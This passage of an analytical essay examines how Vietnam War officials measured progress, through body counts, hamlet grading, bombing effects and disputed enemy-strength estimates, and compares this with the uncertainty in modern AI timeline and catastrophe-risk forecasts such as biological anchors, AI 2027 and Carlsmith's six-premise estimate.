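After the war Douglas Kinnard, a retired Army brigadier general, asked his fellow generals what they had thought of the numbers and published the answers in *The War Managers* (1977). He sent 60 questions to 173 generals who had held commands in South Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, according to War Room, the Army War College's online journal. According to the book's description at World of Books, a bookseller, 67 per cent responded, or about 116 generals, and Kinnard then interviewed twenty of them.

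History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reports that nearly two-thirds of the generals Kinnard surveyed said units had "often inflated" the body count. One wrote that many commanders had "resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief", meaning their removal from command. Another shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies.

The survey shows what the generals believed but not how large the errors were, and a third of those Kinnard approached did not reply. Officers looking back on a lost war also had a motive to blame the way Washington measured progress. Still, they were admitting to false reporting in their own service, in units that some of them had commanded.

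Soldiers described how the pressure worked. Guernica's *Anything That Moves* quotes an officer of the 9th Infantry Division who kept his patrol in the field because he knew he would be in trouble if he returned without a body count or a prisoner. Enlisted men could earn beach leave, medals, extra beer or lighter duties by producing bodies, some of which were those of civilians. In 1970 the Army's general counsel examined whether the count encouraged troops to break the rules on when they could fire, and found "a certain inescapable logic" to the accusation.

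The national total may have been less wrong than these stories suggest, because many communist soldiers died where no American or South Vietnamese unit could count them. Those missing deaths offset some of the inflation in the total, but a general comparing two of his battalions could still reward the one that lied. And a unit that killed a farmer and reported a guerrilla appeared to bring the crossover nearer, even though it may have driven the farmer's relatives to join the insurgents.

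Body counts were inflated, and they were also a bad proxy for whether South Vietnam would survive. Independent inspectors could in principle have made the counts accurate, but that would not have fixed the second problem.

### Sorties and tons

The Air Force preferred to count sorties (single flights by single aircraft) and tons of bombs dropped. Between 1965 and 1972, American aircraft flew 3.4 million combat sorties in Southeast Asia. The United States dropped more than twice the tonnage of explosives used in the Second World War, about 500 pounds for every inhabitant of South Vietnam.

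Sortie counts and bomb tonnage measure effort. An air force judged by sorties can improve its score by sending two half-loaded aircraft instead of one full one, and one judged by tonnage can bomb empty forest. Neither figure shows whether the bombs hit a guerrilla camp or a school.

Dell and Querubin cite declassified studies in which Enthoven's office at the Pentagon found that more than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to current intelligence. Corps commanders planned most of these attacks in advance and drew on a fixed quota of sorties. Before 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions to allocate a sortie. As the air war grew, the military cut this procedure back so that planners could allocate more sorties. Half the bombs dropped by the F-105, a common bomber, fell more than 447 feet from the target, so planners could expect it to hit a village but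 not to hit only the insurgents there.

### Grading the hamlets

The Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) addressed the political question more directly. Versions of it ran from 1967 to 1974, according to the National Archives' *HES70 Technical Documentation* (2023). At first, American advisers in each district graded every hamlet from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions, so the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective measure.

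From July 1969 the advisers and their subordinates answered 169 questions, some monthly and some quarterly, about each hamlet's security, politics and economy. They worked with South Vietnamese district and province chiefs, visited hamlets and interviewed residents. Clerks then punched the answers onto cards for mainframe computers in Saigon and Washington. Nobody collected answers in the hamlets that the insurgents controlled, which were about 3 per cent of all hamlets.

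The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups, called submodels, and gave the hamlet a score in each. It started by treating the five grades as equally likely. Then, for each answer, it looked up how probable that answer would be in an A hamlet, a B hamlet and so on, and updated the five probabilities using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The table shows this calculation for one answer, "no attack this month", using invented probabilities.

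| Grade | Points | Chance of "no attack" in such a hamlet (per cent) | Updated probability of the grade (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 90 | 30 |
| B | 4 | 80 | 27 |
| C | 3 | 60 | 20 |
| D | 2 | 40 | 13 |
| E | 1 | 30 | 10 |

Each updated probability is the chance in the third column divided by the column's total, 300. Weighting the points by these probabilities gives an average of 3.53, which the computer would round to 4, a B. If whoever supplied the probabilities had thought "no attack" slightly more common in bad hamlets, at 50 per cent for D and 40 for E, the average would fall to 3.41 and the hamlet would get a C, although nothing in the hamlet had changed.

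The designers got the real probabilities by surveying officers in the field. They told the officers "you have been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor" and asked for estimates for one of the submodels. The replies varied widely. The designers threw out those more than two standard deviations from the average and averaged the rest. This replaced the advisers' open guesses about hamlets with hidden guesses about probabilities, which neither the advisers nor the planners who used the scores were likely to question.

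The computer then combined the rounded scores two or three at a time until a single grade remained. When it combined two, it averaged them and rounded down. A hamlet with scores of 4.7 and 4.50 would have both rounded to five and get a final grade of A, while one with 4.7 and 4.49 would have them rounded to five and four and get a B. Military planners received only the final grade for each hamlet.

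David Donovan, who watched advisers collect the data, wrote in a 1985 memoir that they were overworked, delegated or rushed the job, and raised the scores over time to show progress. Dell and Querubin accept that haste was probably common but point out that scores tended to fall in the period they studied. This is evidence against steady inflation, though conditions could have been worsening faster than the advisers admitted. Large changes in the score corresponded closely to changes in security. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, a later study, used the same records to show that killings of civilians depended on how much territory each side controlled. The data therefore contained real information, and the problem was more with the final grade and how planners used it.

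### Did the bombing work?

Planners used the grades, among other things, to decide where to bomb. Officials expected bombing to weaken the insurgents by killing them, breaking their morale and making it too dangerous for villagers to help them. Comparing bombed and unbombed hamlets cannot test this, because planners bombed places where the insurgency was already strong.

Dell and Querubin avoided the problem by using the way scores were rounded into grades. Two hamlets just on either side of a rounding threshold were almost equally secure, but one received a worse grade. The computers had never printed or saved the unrounded scores, so the two economists had to recalculate every score. They used probability tables they found in uncatalogued documents at Fort McNair, an Army post in Washington, and questionnaire answers from tapes that had survived because a lawsuit against IBM required them.

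In the quarter after grading, hamlets just below a threshold suffered air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas in a larger share of months than hamlets just above it. The difference was 5.4 percentage points, and the average was 28 per cent. The two groups had been similar before grading. During a 1969 trial, when the computer produced grades but nobody distributed them, falling below a threshold made no difference to later bombing. Dell and Querubin also did not find that the grades affected where ground troops or development teams went.

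The next table gives their estimates of what happened when a hamlet went from no strikes to the average, which was strikes in 26 per cent of the months between the grading and the American withdrawal.

| Outcome | Average across hamlets (per cent) | Estimated effect of bombing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Armed insurgents present | 19 | +15 |
| Guerrilla squad in the village | 38 | +27 |
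| Insurgents' political organisation active | 25 | +25 |
| Attack by insurgents | 16 | +9 |

Bombing also made the local government 25 percentage points less likely to collect taxes and reduced access to primary school by 16 points. It made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and so made further bombing more likely. A planner who saw grades fall in bombed areas could easily have concluded that those areas needed more bombing.

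The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Falling below a threshold changed the long-run frequency of strikes by only 4.4 percentage points, so the table's figures are scaled up from differences about a sixth as large. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 5 points to 49 for guerrilla squads, and it includes zero for attacks. The estimates apply only to hamlets that planners bombed because of a grade. Planners would have bombed important targets anyway when they had good intelligence about them, and those strikes may have worked better. But armed forces records and opinion surveys showed effects in the same direction as the hamlet data, so biased questionnaires are unlikely to have produced the result.

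Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between a Marine region and an Army region. The Marines put more emphasis than the Army on protecting villages and on development projects. Insurgents attacked less often on the Marine side, and residents there viewed both the United States and their own government more favorably. Other ways the two services differed may explain some of these differences.

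### One grade for many different hamlets

Ben Connable, a RAND analyst and retired Marine intelligence officer, argues that the problems with measuring progress in Vietnam began with aggregating data centrally. His *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012) compares measurement in Vietnam with later practice in Afghanistan and finds faults at every stage in both wars: the choice of what to count, the accuracy and consistency of the counting, and the way officials interpreted the totals. Counterinsurgency is fought locally, and he thought assessments should keep the local context instead of averaging it away. In a later chapter on Vietnam, summarised by Williams, Bexfield and colleagues in *Innovation in Operations Assessment*, he traced the methods back to the Second World War and Korea and noted that collecting the data sometimes led to deaths.

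A reviewer of his book in Strategic Studies Quarterly went further, arguing that an increase in roadside bombs could be a retreating enemy's last effort in one hamlet and a sign of new insurgents in another. If so, adding the two hamlets' counts together would be misleading even if the counts were accurate and measured the right things.

This argument is convincing about progress reports but less convincing as a case against all central data, since Dell and Querubin needed standard questions from thousands of hamlets to find out what bombing did. A district adviser who saw a bombed village turn hostile could not have known whether it would have done so anyway. Dell and Querubin were asking a narrow question about cause and effect, while the wartime headquarters wanted a summary of how the war was going. Robert Komer, who had run the pacification programme that collected the hamlet data, called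 Vietnam the "least solidly analyzed conflict in living memory" and suggested that scholars might have to make full use of the system's records.

### The analysts outside the chain of command

The Office of Systems Analysis analysed the Vietnam War while it was being fought but did not direct it, though popular accounts often blame McNamara's analysts for running the war by numbers. War on the Rocks calls Vietnam the most infamous failure of their approach and notes that the office was officially responsible for evaluating the war. In *How Much Is Enough?*, Enthoven and Smith wrote that the office had no part in the war before mid-1965 and was never close to decisions about operations afterwards. They were defending their own record, but the chain of command supports their account. Orders went through the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pacific commander to Westmoreland, and Enthoven was not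 in that chain. The same defence does not cover McNamara, who did have authority over the war.

Systems analysts in the Pentagon published a monthly *Southeast Asia Analysis Report*. Thayer's *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War* collects the articles from its fifty issues in twelve volumes, on subjects from the air war to inflation. The analysts' most damaging finding for the strategy of attrition was that the enemy largely controlled its own losses.

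Enthoven put the argument to McNamara in May 1967, when Westmoreland was asking for about 200,000 more troops. His memorandum, later printed in the Pentagon Papers (the Defense Department's secret history of the war), reported that the enemy had started the shooting in more than 90 per cent of company-sized firefights. Enemy losses depended on how often the enemy chose to fight. Enthoven thought the enemy could probably hold its losses to about 2,000 a week however many Americans were there. He expected it to keep them low enough to bear indefinitely, but high enough to tempt Washington into sending more men until the American public turned against the war.

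If Enthoven was right, Westmoreland could not reach a lasting crossover by adding troops, because the other side controlled its own rate of loss. Enthoven reached this conclusion without a better measure of progress, by using the Army's own combat reports to see who had started each fight. Commanders had less reason to falsify that than the number of dead. His estimate of 2,000 a week still relied on the body count, but his argument did not depend on an exact figure.

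McNamara, who by then had serious doubts, opposed the full request, and Johnson approved only about a quarter of it. Westmoreland kept pursuing attrition until he left Vietnam in 1968. Some of his subordinates already disliked the strategy. General Frederick Weyand, who commanded the 25th Infantry Division, objected to the body count and to "search and destroy", the large sweeps the Army hoped would force the enemy to fight. When Kinnard later asked the generals about search and destroy, 38 per cent called it sound, 26 per cent sound at first but not later, and 32 per cent unsound, according to HistoryNet.

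## Private pessimism and public optimism about Vietnam

McNamara had been voicing doubts in private for about a year and a half when Enthoven warned in May 1967 that more troops would not win a war of attrition. In 1962, however, McNamara had told a reporter that "every quantitative measure we have shows we're winning this war". He may well have believed it, since the official intelligence soon became optimistic too. According to *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, by the retired CIA analyst Harold Ford, the CIA's director, John McCone, sent back a draft estimate in February 1963 that called the struggle "protracted and costly" at best, and told the analysts to consult senior policymakers. In April he approved a version that described the situation as improving. Within a year, after a coup in which South Vietnam's president was murdered, McCone was calling the outlook "very bad".

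### Two war games

In 1964 President Johnson's advisers were debating whether bombing North Vietnam would save the South. In April the Joint Chiefs tested the idea in a war game called SIGMA I, with mid-ranking officers and officials as players. When the American team escalated, the North Vietnamese team sent more troops south. The Americans then had to choose between a much larger war, which might bring in China, and a retreat that would damage their prestige. The players in SIGMA II, held that September, were more senior and included the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser. That game also ended in stalemate. In the game, the president sent a force of Marines to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965, ten days before Johnson actually sent one.

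Ford, who played in SIGMA I, found only one senior official who paid much attention to its result, Under Secretary of State George Ball. Ball asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was still considering air attacks, and apparently got no answer.

The games alone were weak evidence, because the players were guessing how North Vietnam would respond. Ford himself had objected to some of SIGMA I's assumptions. But in November a panel of intelligence officers also concluded that bombing would probably not work, because most North Vietnamese lived in farming villages that could largely support themselves. When Johnson met his advisers on 19 November, Rusk, McNamara and William Bundy, who had chaired the wider study, did not mention the panel's doubts, and their final report also left out those doubts.

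The intelligence agencies had not always been pessimistic. In October they predicted that gradual bombing would probably make North Vietnam suspend its attacks for a time. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, and it was right.

The public knew little of this. According to The New York Times summary of the Pentagon Papers, the administration began planning for open war in the spring of 1964, a year before it revealed how deeply it was involved. That October, Johnson told voters that he would not send American boys to do the fighting that Asian boys should do for themselves.

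### McNaughton's percentages and Ball's dissent

American aircraft were regularly bombing the North by 9 March 1965. On 24 March John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, drafted a memorandum for McNamara, *Proposed Course of Action re Vietnam* (1965), which Hostos Community College has put online. He called the situation "bad and deteriorating" and divided American aims into percentages:

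- 70 per cent was to avoid a humiliating defeat that would damage America's reputation as a guarantor;
- 20 per cent was to keep South Vietnam and its neighbours out of Chinese hands;
- 10 per cent was to let the South Vietnamese enjoy a better and freer life.

These figures were a criterion in the systems analysts' sense, not measurements, and they help explain why a pessimist might recommend escalation. However badly the war went, McNaughton wanted the United States to come out of it looking like a "good doctor" who had kept promises, taken risks and "gotten bloodied".

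Others shared McNaughton's concern. According to the Pentagon Papers, the word "humiliation", or something like it, appears in countless memoranda from that spring and summer (Famous Trials, *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*). Ball worried about humiliation too, but drew the opposite conclusion. In October 1964 he had sent Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy a long paper whose four options included a political settlement, according to the State Department. *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam* (Ball, 1 July 1965) argued that heavy American casualties would start a "well-nigh irreversible process", after which the United States could not stop short of its full objectives without humiliation. Ball thought humiliation more likely than success.

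McNaughton and Ball disagreed about whether leaving early would do more damage than fighting and losing, and some invented scores illustrate why this mattered. Suppose that success is worth 100 points and has one chance in three. If leaving now is worth nothing, but losing after a hard fight saves half of America's reputation, then a lost war is worth 35 by McNaughton's weights. Fighting is worth about 57 on average, much more than leaving, even though it will probably fail. If Ball is right that an early exit does less damage, leaving might be worth 35 and a lost war nothing. Fighting is then worth 33 on average, so leaving is slightly better. If the odds of success are even, however, fighting is better again, by 50 to 35. These scores leave out the people who would die, because McNaughton gave their deaths no separate weight.

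Ball was right about the war, but not all of his predictions came true. In a 1966 *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*, he predicted that sustained bombing would "more than likely" lead to war with China. Johnson continued the bombing for more than two years, and no such war followed.

### McNamara's odds

In the summer of 1965 McNamara still thought a larger war could succeed. In a memorandum excerpted in *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, he wrote that the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, "are winning now". On 20 July he warned that about 500 Americans a month might be dying by the end of the year, but he expected the South Vietnamese to "probably see the thing through", according to Vassar College's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara's Memo to President Johnson*.

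McNamara was less hopeful by the end of the year. In a memorandum of 30 November, he acknowledged that sending more troops would not guarantee success (Dawes, 2021, *A Recommendation for Troop Increases*). Johnson saw the memorandum, according to *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964–1968, Volume III* (Office of the Historian).

On 18 December the President and his advisers discussed a pause in the bombing. Jack Valenti, a White House aide, took the notes, which the Office of the Historian has published as *Notes of Meeting*. McNamara put the chance of a military solution at "one out of three or one in two", and moments later at "one in three or two in three". Either Valenti misheard or McNamara was improvising. The range from one in three to two in three is wide enough to change the decision in the example above. Johnson observed that no military action would make victory sure. "That's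 right," McNamara answered. "We have been too optimistic." He also acknowledged that this seemed to contradict his request for a huge increase, to 400,000 men.

In October 1966 McNamara wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that he saw "no reasonable way to bring the war to an end soon". He wrote that the effort to win over the countryside had "if anything gone backward", and that bombing had neither broken North Vietnam's morale nor significantly reduced the flow of men and supplies. He did think that American troops had prevented a communist military victory. According to the State Department, at a news conference on Johnson's ranch in Texas the next month, he reminded reporters that the enemy had been "approaching possible victory" some fifteen months before. This matched what he had told Johnson, but in private he had also said that he could not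 see how to end the war soon.

Daniel Ellsberg, who flew home from Vietnam with McNamara that October, described a sharper contrast in a memoir decades later. He recalled that McNamara insisted on the plane that the underlying situation had become worse, then told reporters after landing that there had been great progress.

### Counting the enemy

Public optimism began to affect the analysis itself in the dispute over the number of enemy fighters. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, first studied Viet Cong morale. When he combined desertions with body counts, he wondered how much longer the insurgents could fight, according to a CIA review of a biography of him. Then he read captured documents and concluded that there were two or three times as many insurgents as the official figures showed. In Phu Yen province, the CIA had estimated 1,400 communists, while the Viet Cong's own lists had 11,000, according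 to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of December 21*.

The count of enemy forces mattered because planners judged the war partly by the ratio of allied to enemy troops. In January 1967 George Carver, who handled Vietnam for the CIA's director, recommended telling Congress that the allies outnumbered the enemy by about four to one. The same month he advised a colleague that the official enemy count should perhaps be doubled, which would have cut the ratio to about two to one.

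Most of the disagreement was over irregulars, who included full-time guerrillas and part-time village militia. Westmoreland's headquarters estimated their number at 112,760, a figure it had not changed for over a year and a half. The table lists the main estimates in Ford's history.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Enemy strength |
|---|---|---|
| July 1966 | National Intelligence Estimate | 285,000–305,000 |
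| December 1966 | Sam Adams | 600,000 |
| May 1967 | Westmoreland's headquarters | 292,000 |
| May 1967 | CIA, for the State Department | About 500,000 |
| September 1967 | Agreement in Saigon | 249,000, plus 85,000 political cadres |
| November 1967 | Special National Intelligence Estimate | 188,000–208,000 |

Some of the military's own analysts agreed with the CIA. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the military's count, told the CIA's George Allen in July 1967 that he too believed the figure was 500,000 but had to stay under 300,000. Allen is the source for that conversation, but a cable of 20 August from General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, supports his account. Abrams calculated that including the militia would raise the total from the 299,000 given to the press to at least 420,000. "We have been projecting an image of success over the recent months," he wrote, and reporters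 would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" from the increase. He wanted to leave the militia out entirely.

Carver took a team to Saigon in September to settle the matter. He cabled the CIA's director, Richard Helms, that Westmoreland had apparently given his staff what amounted to an order not to exceed 300,000. Robert Komer, by then in charge of pacification, lectured Carver for an hour on the need to protect the image of progress. After three days Carver gave way, over Adams's protests, and agreed to an estimate with no number for the militia. Komer and Adams later said that Helms had told him to compromise, which Carver denied. Helms recalled that he had wanted an agreement and thought "it didn't mean a damn" which figures it contained.

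The November estimate was nearly 100,000 lower than the one from July 1966. It explained that the categories had changed, and acknowledged deep in the text that the enemy's whole organisation was considerably larger. But the conclusions at the front gave only the low figures. Anyone who compared the two totals would have seen a steep decline, although the estimates counted different things.

Defenders of the agreement had a reasonable case about definitions. Officers in Saigon argued that the militia were hard to count and had little military importance. Carver later said the agreed total had been about right, since the enemy had been unable to follow up its 1968 offensive. The political scientist James Wirtz has explained the dispute as a disagreement between organisations about who was a combatant.

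In an annotated guide to the controversy, the historian Edwin Moïse calls this a misunderstanding. The strongest evidence for his view comes from Westmoreland's libel suit against CBS, which had broadcast Adams's charges in 1982. Hawkins and Westmoreland's former intelligence chief, Joseph McChristian, both testified that they knew at the time that the ceiling was artificial. A narrower definition would also have had to apply to enemy losses. If patrols counted dead militiamen while the estimate left out living ones, the enemy would have seemed closer to running out of men than it was.

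### The progress campaign and the Tet offensive

In the summer of 1967 the White House began a campaign, led by Bundy's successor, Walt Rostow, to build public support for the war. In September Rostow asked the CIA for a list of only positive developments. According to Allen, Helms attached a note warning that the list was not a true picture of the war, and Rostow removed it before passing the list to Johnson. On 21 November, eight days after the new estimate came out, Westmoreland told the National Press Club that he was "absolutely certain" the enemy was losing.

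At the end of January 1968, during the Tet holiday, communist forces attacked cities throughout South Vietnam. Moïse considers the battle an American military victory, but it stunned a public that had heard for months how weak the enemy was becoming. The low count of enemy forces was only one reason for the surprise. In December the CIA's Saigon station had warned that the coming offensive would probably decide the future direction of the war, but Carver told the White House that this was not the CIA's considered view. General Weyand, who thought that headquarters was underestimating local Viet Cong forces, persuaded Westmoreland to bring more troops back to Saigon shortly before the attack.

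### Why they went on

Ellsberg, who had worked for McNaughton and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, argued in his 1971 essay "The Quagmire Myth and the Stalemate Machine" that when presidents made their major decisions on the war, advisers had usually told them that the step they chose would not be enough. In his view, presidents took it anyway because they did not want to lose South Vietnam to communism before the next election. He rejected the popular story that presidents had stumbled into the war because advisers kept promising that one more small step would win it.

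Leslie Gelb, who had directed the Pentagon Papers study, and Richard Betts agreed with Ellsberg that presidents had known the odds. In *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) they argued that the system had "worked", because officials gave presidents realistic estimates and a range of views. They emphasized more than Ellsberg did that most of Washington believed for years that the United States had to stop communism in Vietnam. Leaders who believed this overrode the pessimistic advice.

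The records from late 1965 and 1966 fit both accounts, since Johnson had heard McNamara's doubts and Ball's objections, but they don't show whether he cared more about elections or about communism. The system worked less well in other years. McCone had pessimism edited out of the 1963 estimate, Johnson's advisers did not pass on the intelligence panel's doubts in November 1964, and the 1967 estimate left out the militia. Officials with less access had only the 1967 estimate to go on, but Johnson was probably not deceived about the militia, since Rostow had warned him how the press might treat a higher count, and Helms told Johnson he had considered not publishing the estimate at all.

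Domestic politics is the best-supported motive for the 1967 figures, because Abrams and others wrote it down. Loyalty and access mattered too. Vice President Hubert Humphrey sent Johnson a scathing private critique of escalation in February 1965, but supported the war in public until late in his own 1968 campaign. McCone argued with Johnson about tactics, lost his close relationship with him and resigned. Ford suspects that Helms conceded the count partly to keep his access to policymakers while the CIA was also arguing with the military over whether the bombing worked. That may have been a sensible trade, since Carver later thought the CIA's bombing studies were its most important contribution to Johnson's decision to curtail the bombing in March 1968.

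Some officials really believed that the next measure might work. Even in his pessimistic memorandum of October 1966, McNamara proposed a billion-dollar barrier of fences, mines and sensors to keep out North Vietnamese troops, and thought it could eventually work.

Others were as optimistic in private as in public. At the December 1965 meeting Rusk said he was more optimistic than McNamara, "but I can't prove it". Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador in Saigon, told Johnson that many of the previous year's worries were gone, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting With President Johnson*. In March 1967 Carver privately gave better than even odds that within about eighteen months only the "willfully obtuse" would deny that the insurgency was failing.

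Komer was just as confident at a White House meeting that month, so he may have sincerely thought that a higher count would mislead the public about a war the United States was winning. But according to Allen, Komer told Carver that the true figure was "beside the point".

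## AI forecasts and risk estimates as models

Sam Adams could check the official count of enemy fighters against the Viet Cong's own lists. Researchers can also check forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, often within months, by testing new models as companies release them, but they have no similar way to check estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The same people often make both kinds of forecast, so readers may trust someone's estimate of catastrophe because that person was right about test scores.

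### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI with effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. She compared training an AI system with the biological processes that produced human intelligence, and estimated how much computation each involved. Her lowest estimate, or "anchor", was the computation one brain performs while growing up, which is about 10²⁴ operations over thirty years if a brain performs 10¹⁵ a second. Her highest was the computation of every nervous system in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra weighted these and four other anchors, then projected how far the price of computing would fall, how much algorithms would improve and how much companies would spend. Her median date was about 2050.

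The forecast depends heavily on the choice of anchor. If the computing power effectively available for the largest training run grows tenfold every two years, moving from the lowest anchor to the highest delays the forecast by 34 years. Cotra could look up the price of chips, and neuroscientists had rough estimates for the brain, but no experiment could show which anchor was right, or whether any of them was. In 2022 she brought her median forward to about 2040.

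In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) call such assumptions far more tenuous than the ones scientists use to estimate asteroid risk. They add that such a forecast does not address whether people would lose control of the AI once they had built it.

### The AI 2027 timeline model

By 2025 forecasters had a more direct measure. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an AI evaluation organisation, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Its 80 per cent horizon is shorter because it requires greater reliability. Between 2019 and 2025 the longest 50 per cent horizon doubled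 about every seven months, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic extended this trend for *AI 2027* to forecast when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that could do the work of its best engineers much faster and more cheaply. They started from an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half, and Lifland guessed ten years. They gave about 40 per cent probability each to steady doubling and to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. They also assumed that AI would speed up AI research, which brought every date forward.

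A computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the code and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The main target was the superexponential curve. Its doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and the total time for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

This total stays below 45 months however large n becomes, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting point. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave 2026 as the most likely year for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035.

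The next table shows how long the horizon takes to grow from 15 minutes to each forecaster's requirement, assuming 2,000 working hours a year and ignoring any speed-up of research.

| Horizon required | Doublings | Steady doubling (months) | Each doubling 10 per cent shorter (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years of work | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times Jurkovic's. The difference adds 28 months with steady doubling but only 8 on the superexponential curve. A reader who saw the two forecasters' dates close together might have thought the result robust, when much of the agreement came from the shape of the curve. The 10 per cent was also a guess, and the original simulations did not vary it.

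Past data could not determine the shape of the growth curve. METR's chart had eleven points, and titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to them almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a horizon of a few months of work. Six defensible curves gave dates for a superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never.

The team's preferred method had a different fault. Its code used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves for when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The write-up described finding these dates by fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the code never used the curve. Lifland said the fit had "informed" the dates. Kistiakowsky had found something similar in Omaha, where the planners emphasized their use of computers but relied mainly on judgment.

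### The reply and the revisions

The forecasters paid titotal and another critic $500 each, and AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledged several errors. With Lifland's inputs, the corrections moved the time-horizon model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 per cent to about 30 per cent.

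They kept the superexponential curve and even decided they should have given it more weight. A time horizon is a length of human working time, so an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite one, which steady doubling never reaches. This is a reasonable argument that the curve must bend upwards at some point if such an AI is possible. But the forecast date depends on when the curve bends and how sharply, and the argument doesn't establish either.

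The team also publishes its old forecasts, which few Cold War analysts did. The table gives the years by which Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. The figures come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which defines AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

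| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

In April 2026 both men moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this mostly to new measurements, which showed that horizons had kept growing quickly. But Kokotajlo also changed the horizon he thought was needed to automate all coding. He lowered it from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

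That August the team added a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. In a simple version from AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and expected full automation at an uplift of 20. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. But current uplift is uncertain. In a survey, Anthropic's employees put it at about 4 on average, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would lengthen it to 44. Outsiders cannot easily narrow this range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

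Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, time horizons and company revenue all gave him nearly the same date. However, the team admitted that it might have been "subconsciously biased" when it chose the inputs. The three estimates are also not independent, because the same forecaster made them all.

### Six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy, used a different technique in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the path to a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5 per cent. The last two columns show how this result changes if one estimate falls or rises by ten percentage points.

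| Premise | Estimate (per cent) | Result if 10 points lower | Result if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build capable AI that plans and understands its strategic position | 65 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Making it aligned is much harder than making it misaligned but attractive to use | 40 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
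| Humanity permanently loses almost all its power | 40 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| All six together | | 1.6 | 12.7 |

Changing the probability of any one premise by ten points makes little difference, but lowering all six by ten points gives a result of 1.6 per cent, and raising them all gives 12.7 (the last premise can rise only to 100). Ten points is a modest error for a judgment about machines that do not exist. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, which is within this range.

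All six of Carlsmith's probabilities could easily be wrong in the same direction, because several depend on the same unknown. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and the third, fourth and fifth premises have probabilities of 70, 90 and 70 per cent if it is hard and 10, 40 and 10 per cent if it is easy. These average to Carlsmith's figures of 40, 65 and 40 per cent, which multiply to about 10 per cent. But the probability that all three premises hold is 44 per cent in the hard case and 0.4 per cent in the easy one, or 22 per cent on average. This raises the overall risk from 5 to 11 per cent.

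Carlsmith's instruction to assume the earlier premises should prevent this mistake. Someone who assumes the third premise should conclude that alignment is probably hard and, in the example, raise the next two estimates to 84 and 66 per cent. This is difficult to do by intuition. People are also reluctant to assign any step a probability close to 100 per cent, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the product. An author may also overestimate the risk by leaving out a step that the catastrophe requires.

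### Forecasting tournaments

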